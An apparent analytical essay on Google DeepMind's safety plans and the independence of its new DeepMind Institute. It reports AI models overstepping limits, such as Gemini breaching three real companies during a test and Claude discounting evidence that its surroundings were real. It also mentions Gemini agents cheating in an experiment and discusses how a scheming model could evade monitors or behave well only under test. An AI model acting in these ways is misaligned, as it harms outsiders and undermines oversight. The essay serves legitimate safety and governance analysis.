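Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. Ordinary engineering practice already offers ways to reduce mistakes, such as testing and gradual release, while structural risks depend on institutions and incentives that a laboratory can't change by altering a model. (The institute's essays on jobs and global benefit are largely about those structural questions.)

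To prevent misuse, Google DeepMind's safety teams propose identifying which models have dangerous abilities and keeping those abilities away from people who would abuse them. A company can secure the model's weights, train the model to refuse harmful requests, restrict access and monitor use. Red teams then test these safeguards by trying to defeat them.

The first of two lines of defence against misalignment is to train a model to pursue the goals its developer intends, which becomes difficult once the model's work is too complicated for a person to judge. Amplified oversight is meant to address this by having AI help people check AI. In a debate, for example, one copy of a model defends an answer and another looks for flaws in it. A person who couldn't have found a mistake in 10,000 lines of code may be able to judge whether a particular line is wrong once the second copy points it out.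 This works only if exposing a false answer is easier than defending one, and researchers have not established that for every kind of task.

The second line of defence assumes that the first has failed. The company treats the model like an employee who might be disloyal, limits what it can reach, monitors its actions and has people or other models review suspicious ones. An advantage is that nobody has to prove the model's aims are good. The main weakness is that a sufficiently capable model might learn to evade the monitor.

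The plan also relies on AI improving without large, sudden jumps, so that researchers can test and correct their methods on weaker models before stronger ones arrive. Shah and colleagues accept that AI could speed up AI research. If progress became fast enough, a method that worked in March might not have been properly tested on June's models. The Argon report's finding about research speed therefore matters for the whole programme as well as for one threshold.

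Later work has filled in parts of the plan. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) set out five tests of whether a model can reason its way around oversight and eleven of whether it understands its own situation. None of the frontier models tested reached a worrying level. The paper built a safety case on this result. It argued that a model needs both abilities to do severe harm by scheming, and that the tested models almost certainly can't do such harm because the tests show they lack these abilities.

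Such an argument gets weaker as models improve. Once a model passes the tests, the company has to argue either that its safeguards would stop a scheming model or that this model is very unlikely to scheme. Version 3.1 allows both arguments at the stealth and situational awareness threshold. The second is harder to support, because a competent schemer would also behave well during tests.

The company has also expanded the areas of risk the framework covers, as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post that first accompanied Version 3.0.

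### The institute and the safety teams compared

| | DeepMind Institute | Safety teams and review bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Publish ideas and start debate about AGI | Find and reduce severe risks from Google's own models |
| Access to unreleased models | None disclosed, though some authors have it through their jobs | Yes, for testing |
| Power to delay a release | None disclosed | Teams supply the evidence, and an unnamed governance function must accept the risk |
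| Audience | The public, policymakers and scholars | Managers first, then customers, governments and researchers |
| Form of output | Signed essays | Tests, safeguards, safety cases, safety reports and research papers |
| Review | No process disclosed | Internal review, with outside testing for some risks |
| Does it commit Google? | No | The framework does, within the limits of its wording; research papers don't |

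The last row needs some care because the framework contains both firm and loose promises. Google DeepMind writes that external release of a model that has reached a threshold happens "only after" the governance function has accepted the risk. A journalist could fairly ask whether the company kept that commitment. Elsewhere, the company writes that it "may" disclose information to outside organisations, which leaves it free to disclose nothing. It reviews the framework at least once a year and can change it.

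The law may also require Google to follow Version 3.1. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, though it isn't clear whether Google relies on Version 3.1 or another document to meet this requirement. No comparable law makes a company follow an essay by one of its staff.

The safety teams don't have a veto of their own either. A researcher who finds a dangerous ability reports it, and somebody else decides whether the risk is acceptable. "Google DeepMind's safety team approved the model" is therefore a poor description of a release unless the company has said so.

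Most of the confusion arises because the same people write for both the institute and the company. Dragan signed an institute essay on 16 September and a company post on Gemini's safety on 13 October. The essay, published under the institute's disclaimer, gives her own view and Shah's, while the post, published on Google's corporate blog, gives the company's account of its product. Shah also writes for both, and he publishes research papers, which report findings without committing Google to act on them.

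Legg edits the essays and, at least in 2025, also headed the AGI Safety Council, so he may know facts about unreleased models that bear on an essay but that he has no right to share with its author. This could help the institute avoid publishing a claim he knows to be false, but it could also make him cautious about an accurate essay that touches on confidential work, and readers can't see either effect.

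The best first check is where the document was published, and the second is the verb it uses. A statement that developers *should* do something is a proposal, even if its author runs the relevant team. Only the company can make a commitment that Google *will* do it. If a future version of the framework limited opaque depth, that would be good evidence that an idea from the essay had become policy.

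### The Gemini incident

An accident that became public in the institute's first week tests this distinction. In May 2026, Gemini gained access to protected systems belonging to three real companies during a cybersecurity exercise. Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models, was running the exercise, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). The target was supposed to be a fictional company in a closed environment, but by mistake, the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and the model could reach the internet.

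Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and that it did not damage them. Kerns (2026) reported in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the model also took no information. The arrangements for the test were at fault. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the same security issues had led to similar incidents with other labs' models.

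The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the incident. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, confirmed it in a statement on Friday 18 September, two days after the institute opened. She said Google had made sure the three companies knew and had worked with the testing firm, Irregular, on changes to its procedures. Irregular had published its own explanation of what went wrong. These accounts mention no independent investigator, so the public explanation comes from the company that built the model and the company that ran the test.

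TechSpot complained in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) that Google had kept quiet for months. Irregular said it notified the relevant laboratories in late July. Google confirmed the incident nearly four months after it happened and, unless it knew earlier, about seven weeks after learning of it. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents of their own by then. Some delay is defensible while a company warns the people affected and fixes the vulnerability, but Google waited until a newspaper had reported the incident.

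The company's most debatable judgment, reported in Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), is that this was not a case of misalignment. In its favour, the model was told to break into a target, believed that these systems were part of the exercise and stopped when it learned otherwise. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged its own models' behaviour in similar incidents misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Both companies could be right if Gemini stopped promptly and Claude did not. To check, an outsider would need the full record of what Gemini did and how much evidence it had before it stopped.

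The label matters because Google DeepMind can take past incidents into account when it assesses misalignment risk under its framework, and more incidents would call for stronger safeguards. An incident the company attributes to a badly configured test may count for less in the next assessment.

The accident also shows a difficulty with the framework's exception for trusted testers. The testers had no wish to harm anyone, but the model still reached outsiders. Giving a model to a small, competent group looks low-risk because few people can misuse it, but in this case the number of people with access was a poor guide to how far the model itself could reach.

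The institute played no visible part in any of this. Its home page didn't mention the incident at launch, two days before Google's confirmation. None of the eight pieces the institute had published by late September refers to the incident in its title, and neither do its later essays on work and on AI in research, though any of them could discuss it in passing. *Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm* seems to be about the 100-agent experiment instead.

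That silence is unsurprising for a platform for essays, since Adkins's department was the proper source for a security announcement. But the accident is directly relevant to Hassabis's launch essay, because the standards body he proposes would have to run many more exercises like Irregular's. His proposal would be stronger with a rule on how testers must contain a model while they find out what it can do.

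## Testing how independent of Google the institute is

The institute's silence about the Gemini incident may mean that nobody wanted to write about it, or that someone did and an editor or lawyer said no. Outsiders can't tell which from the website. The tests in this table therefore use facts that outsiders can check or that the institute could easily publish.

| Test | What would show independence | What the institute shows | Strength of the evidence |
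|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Accounts, or money that Google can't withdraw | No accounts; the company probably pays | Moderate, against |
| Who can block a piece | A published rule that gives one editor the final say | A managing editor whose powers nobody has described | None either way |
| Whether outsiders hold editorial power | Outside editors or trustees with votes | Three directors, all senior at Google or Alphabet | Strong, against |
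| Whether pieces oppose the company's interests | A proposal that would cost Google more than its rivals | Proposals that would bind every leading developer | Weak, in favour |
| Whether critics appear | Essays by people who criticise Google or oppose building AGI | One clear outsider, who wrote about utopia | Weak, against |

"Against" here means evidence that the institute depends on Google, not evidence of censorship. None of the coverage of the institute reports any censorship.

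### Money and editorial power

The institute has disclosed nothing about its funding. But an essay site is cheap to run, and a threat to cut its budget would worry its authors much less than a threat to their careers. Eight of the ten people who signed the six pieces with confirmed authors work for Google. Nobody has to tell them which subjects to avoid, because they know that Google pays their salaries and allocates their computing power.

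The institute could also lose its funding for reasons unrelated to any essay. A person quoted by Fortune (2026) in August said that when something underperforms, Google usually responds with "a huge reorg" that moves computing power and priorities elsewhere. A project inside the company might not survive that, though an endowed body would.

The evidence on editorial power is firmer because the DeepMind Institute names the people in charge. Legg, Manyika and Hassabis all work for Google or Alphabet, so if they voted on an essay that embarrassed Google, no outsider would have a vote. They might still publish it. Appointing two outside editors with the power to overrule them would change the result, and the institute could do that in a week. Google and DeepMind have promised or tried several arrangements with outsiders, and what happened to those arrangements is the best guide to how long such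 an appointment might last.

### Earlier attempts at outside oversight

#### The ethics board of 2014

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. In the year before the purchase, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to one unnamed person familiar with the deal. The contract would prevent Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and would give an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". 9to5Google reported this account from a profile in *1843*, a magazine published by *The Economist*.

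No later body had nearly that much formal power. But Google never publicly named the board's members, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it did anything. The contract would also have been awkward to enforce, because after the sale DeepMind's managers would have had to take their own parent company to court.

Another reported condition of the sale was a ban on military use. According to 虎嗅网's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel：AI发展需哲学视角与伦理框架* (2026), a Chinese profile of the laboratory's ethicist Iason Gabriel, Google has since gone against that condition by agreeing to let the American military use its AI for any lawful government purpose. The full terms of the sale aren't public, so it is hard to say whether Google broke a contract, renegotiated it or relied on an exception. In February 2025, Hassabis and Manyika, two of the institute's directors, announced a revision of Google's AI Principles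 that left out an earlier pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

#### DeepMind Ethics and Society, 2017

In October 2017, DeepMind set up a research unit called DeepMind Ethics and Society, with eight staff and six unpaid outside fellows. It is the closest precedent for the institute because it was meant to study and discuss AI's effects on society and had no control over the technology. The fellows could advise and criticise. Being unpaid gave them one less reason to please the company, but it also limited how much work anyone could expect of them.

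James Manyika, one of the six fellows, was then at McKinsey and advised DeepMind from outside. He joined Google in 2022 and now helps run the institute. There is nothing improper about that, but the institute has announced no outside fellows of its own, so it gives outsiders less of a formal role than DeepMind did nine years earlier.

The unit's name later fell out of use, but the laboratory continued to do ethics research. Gabriel, who joined in 2017, still works there. 虎嗅网 reported that the laboratory had much less room for pure research after ChatGPT's success, when Google brought its own language-model researchers into DeepMind and tied its future to the results.

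#### Google's external council, 2019

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, who were to meet four times that year and advise on the responsible use of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

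Google ended the council after a dispute over who belonged on it, and Google's own staff played a large part in its end. The council had never given any advice, so management didn't end it because it disliked the advice. Still, Google had chosen every member and could abolish the council in nine days. It has the same power over the institute, which has no outside members who could protest.

#### The attempt to leave Google

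Hassabis once sought far more independence from Google than any advisory council would have given DeepMind. He and Mustafa Suleyman recruited LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which drew on a book by Sebastian Mallaby. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let the laboratory go. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that DeepMind's proposals had included a legal structure used by non-profit groups. Google merged DeepMind with Brain in 2023.

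Hassabis, one of the institute's directors, has thought that the laboratory needed more independence than Google would give it, so it would be unfair to assume that he doesn't care about independence. But he couldn't get it for the laboratory with three years of work and a billion-dollar pledge, so a disclaimer on a website is unlikely to have secured it for the institute.

The institute also asks much less of Google. The ethics board would have controlled AGI, and the plan with Hoffman would have taken a laboratory away from Google. Google has little to lose by letting Legg publish an essay the company dislikes, which makes some editorial freedom plausible. These cases are therefore good evidence that Google doesn't give outsiders lasting control over its technology, but only weak evidence about whether it would interfere with an essay.

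### How Google DeepMind vets research papers

The *Financial Times* provided more direct evidence on 1 April 2025, when it reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. Seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers needed several approvals before publishing and that certain papers had to wait six months.

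Mora reports in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that the delays applied to papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic". The company had a commercial reason for the delays, since Google researchers published the design of the transformer in 2017 and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reported that researchers could not publish papers that would reveal secrets about Gemini.

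Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays an allegation that the laboratory held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse, as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. This is more serious than protecting trade secrets, which most companies do. Withholding the work on OpenAI doesn't fit simple self-interest, since Google might be expected to enjoy publicising a rival's faults. It looks more like Google wanted to avoid a public fight.

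Google DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that it remained committed to advancing AI research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the laboratory denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said it gave the affected company time to fix the flaws before publication. Neither answer addresses the claim about unflattering comparisons.

That claim matters because filtering papers before publication can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. In a hypothetical case, researchers run 100 comparisons between Google's models and a rival's, and Google's models win 50. If reviewers hold back 20 of the 50 losses, outsiders see 80 studies, and Google's models win 62.5% of them. An essayist who honestly summarised the published studies would then give readers the wrong impression.

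Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, called the new rules the end of "an era of openness and collaboration in AI research". She doubted that the laboratory would release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as readily under the new rules. Her company is building an AI system for scientific work, so it stands to gain from research that Google gives away. She also thought smaller European research groups could stand out by staying open.

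Some later publications suggest that the vetting isn't as strict as the worst accounts imply. Six of the laboratory's researchers published the 100-agent experiment, in which copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated. But when Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured opaque serial depth, they published figures for the Gemma models, whose design is public, and none for Gemini. A rule protecting Gemini's secrets would explain that choice, but so would wanting outsiders to be able to check the arithmetic.

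Neither the institute's home page nor the launch reports by Curi and Constantin mention whether the institute's essays go through this review. The company might not bother to review policy essays, since they contain few technical secrets. But its communications staff might take more interest in an essay by Hassabis or Dragan, which attracts more attention than most papers.

Even if nobody reviews the essays, the vetting of papers could still affect them. Jacobs and Imas based their essay on a working paper, and Shah and Dragan's proposal depends on opaque serial depth, a measure that Shah and his colleagues had already published. If the laboratory had blocked that paper, Shah and Dragan would have had to leave out their central idea or explain it without the evidence. An outside author like Cave doesn't have this problem.

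### Essays against Google's interests

Several essays propose rules that would bind Google along with other developers. These proposals are only weak evidence of the institute's independence, because a rule that slows every competitor can leave a large company no worse off. Shah and Dragan's proposed limit on opaque depth would probably affect OpenAI first, if reports about its Astra model are right. How it would affect Google is unclear, because the company hasn't published Gemini's design.

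Essays on subjects where Google has a particular stake would be better evidence. One such subject is military use of its models, given the reported conditions of the 2014 sale. Another is self-improving AI. Constantin noted that in August a DeepMind executive had tied spending on AI to machines that improve themselves, so an essay arguing that no company should build them would go against a reason the laboratory's management gives for its spending. A third subject, perhaps the most awkward, is the rules on publishing research. The titles of the institute's first eight pieces mention none of these subjects.

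How much that absence matters depends on how often an independent platform would publish such an essay. If it did so with probability *p* each time, and each essay were chosen separately, the chance of seeing none among the first *n* would be

$$(1-p)^n$$

If an independent platform would criticise its host in one essay out of ten (*p* = 0.1), the chance of finding no critical essays among the first eight is about 43%, so their absence is very weak evidence that the institute lacks independence. After thirty essays the chance would be about 4%, and it would be reasonable to suspect that someone was keeping them out. The one in ten is a guess. If the rate were one in twenty, it would take about sixty essays for the chance to fall to a similar level.

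A single essay that mildly criticized Google would be weak evidence of the institute's independence, because a company that wanted its platform to look independent would have good reason to allow one. A detailed criticism of a decision that Google was still defending would be stronger evidence, especially if the author still worked at Google.

### Critics the institute could publish

Hassabis's essay on testing frontier models has already drawn critics who could test the institute's openness. Among the replies collected in *demis hassabis on the new coming age*, Connor Leahy objected to a "self-regulatory organization" because it would give the industry regulatory power. Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, thought that evaluating models and agreeing on voluntary standards was a strange response to the essay's own premises that extinction is possible and only a few years remain. Scher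 argued that developers need to back off.

Scher's objection deserves an answer because Scher accepts what Hassabis says about the danger and disputes only what follows from it. Hassabis could reply that a modest body is better than a prohibition no government will pass, and that his framework allows for a slowdown later. Readers would learn from seeing the two debate this.

Hassabis first published the essay on X, where anyone could answer him publicly. The institute republished it without a place for replies, so a reader who finds it there will see Hassabis's case without Leahy's or Scher's. That probably wasn't why the institute republished it, but the institute could fix the problem by inviting either of them to write a response. Journals routinely print a critic's comment next to a controversial article.

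#### Bilal Chughtai's departure

On Monday 14 September, two days before the institute opened, Bilal Chughtai wrote on X that he had recently resigned from Google DeepMind, where he had worked on AGI safety and alignment. He wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all" and that people might be running out of time to prevent it. According to his LinkedIn profile, cited in a Reuters story that The Express Tribune (2026) ran as *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'*, he had been a research engineer and had left in July, about two months before headlines announced that he had quit.

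According to Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026), Chughtai argued that researchers understand very little about how to train AI systems to reliably want what humans want, and that capabilities are improving faster than alignment. He cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as an example of what could go wrong with a more powerful system. He wanted companies to escape what he called a "manic race" by being more transparent and coordinating with each other. He thought a safe outcome was still possible. His new employer is BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people in AI safety, according to 凤凰网's *又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工：AI可能害死所有人* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report.

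Google gave no substantive response in any of these reports. The Express Tribune said the company had not answered a request made outside business hours, so the lack of a reply that night doesn't mean much.

Josh Engels, another member of the laboratory's AGI safety team, announced that month that he had left about three weeks earlier. He joined METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Kanchwala's article presents both departures as warnings about safety, which is fair to what the two men wrote. But Engels also said he had enjoyed working at DeepMind. He left because he thought the stakes were extremely high and wanted to study where misalignment comes from and whether existing safeguards are adequate.

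None of these reports quotes either man accusing Google of suppressing his research. Both had left before the institute opened, so their departures can't be a judgment on it, and their arguments relied largely on public incidents. Shah and Dragan, who still worked at Google, published a specific technical proposal under their own names that same week, but the starker warning came from Chughtai, who was no longer paid by Google. He may have felt freer to speak after leaving, or he may have left because he already held these views, and two cases are too few to tell which.

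Chughtai's views are fairly close to those of Legg, the institute's managing editor. Legg told the *Financial Times* two days later that capabilities must not outrun safety controls, and Chughtai believes they already do. Both men were open to slowing down. An essay by Chughtai about what he saw at Google would therefore suit the institute's stated subject well, and Legg's decision to accept or refuse it would be better evidence of how independent the institute is than another essay by a director.

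### The cases for and against a company platform

Few named commentators have discussed the institute. Curi's launch report quotes only its three directors, and Leahy's and Scher's objections concern an essay that Hassabis wrote before the institute existed. The closest thing to criticism in the early coverage is a remark in *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* (2026) that the launch gives Hassabis a new platform for his campaign to prepare society for AGI. The remark is descriptive, but it is unflattering because the institute promises broad debate.

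A company platform can skew debate even if nobody lies or censors an essay, because whoever runs it chooses the questions. An official with an hour to read about AI policy may spend it on how to test frontier models or share the gains from AGI, and never get to whether private companies should be building AGI. The company's name also helps its authors get attention. A proposal for a standards body from the chair of Google DeepMind will reach ministers who have never heard of Aaron Scher, whatever the quality of the two arguments.

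The best reply to doubts about the institute's independence is that people inside a laboratory know things that outsiders don't, such as how much AI speeds up Google's own research. Insiders can also act on what they write. Gabriel argued that a model rewarded for pleasing people will learn to flatter them, and the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported that this research influenced how Google trains Gemini. The laboratory also uses his team's framework for judging a model's behaviour by the interests of the AI system, its user, its developer and society. An outside philosopher with the same ideas would have found it much harder to get engineers to use them.

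Another argument in the institute's favour is that signed essays allow colleagues to disagree, whereas a company report usually gives one agreed position. Сизов also saw the essays as part of a wider shift in the safety debate, from general statements of concern towards specific proposals on disclosure and outside control. Specific, signed proposals are easier to criticise, and critics can later ask the writers whether Google adopted them.

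So far there is little visible disagreement. In the clearest example, the launch essay and the piece by Bratton and colleagues differ in emphasis on whether AGI will be a single system or a society of agents, but Manyika signed both. That difference is about the future of the technology, and it wouldn't cause Google to lose a contract or delay a release.

The authors' inside knowledge is a good reason to read the essays but not a reason to consider the institute independent, because they have that knowledge only through their jobs at Google. Shah's job at Google DeepMind lets him write about monitoring models with an authority that few academics have, but it also means the company has a say in which of his results he may publish.
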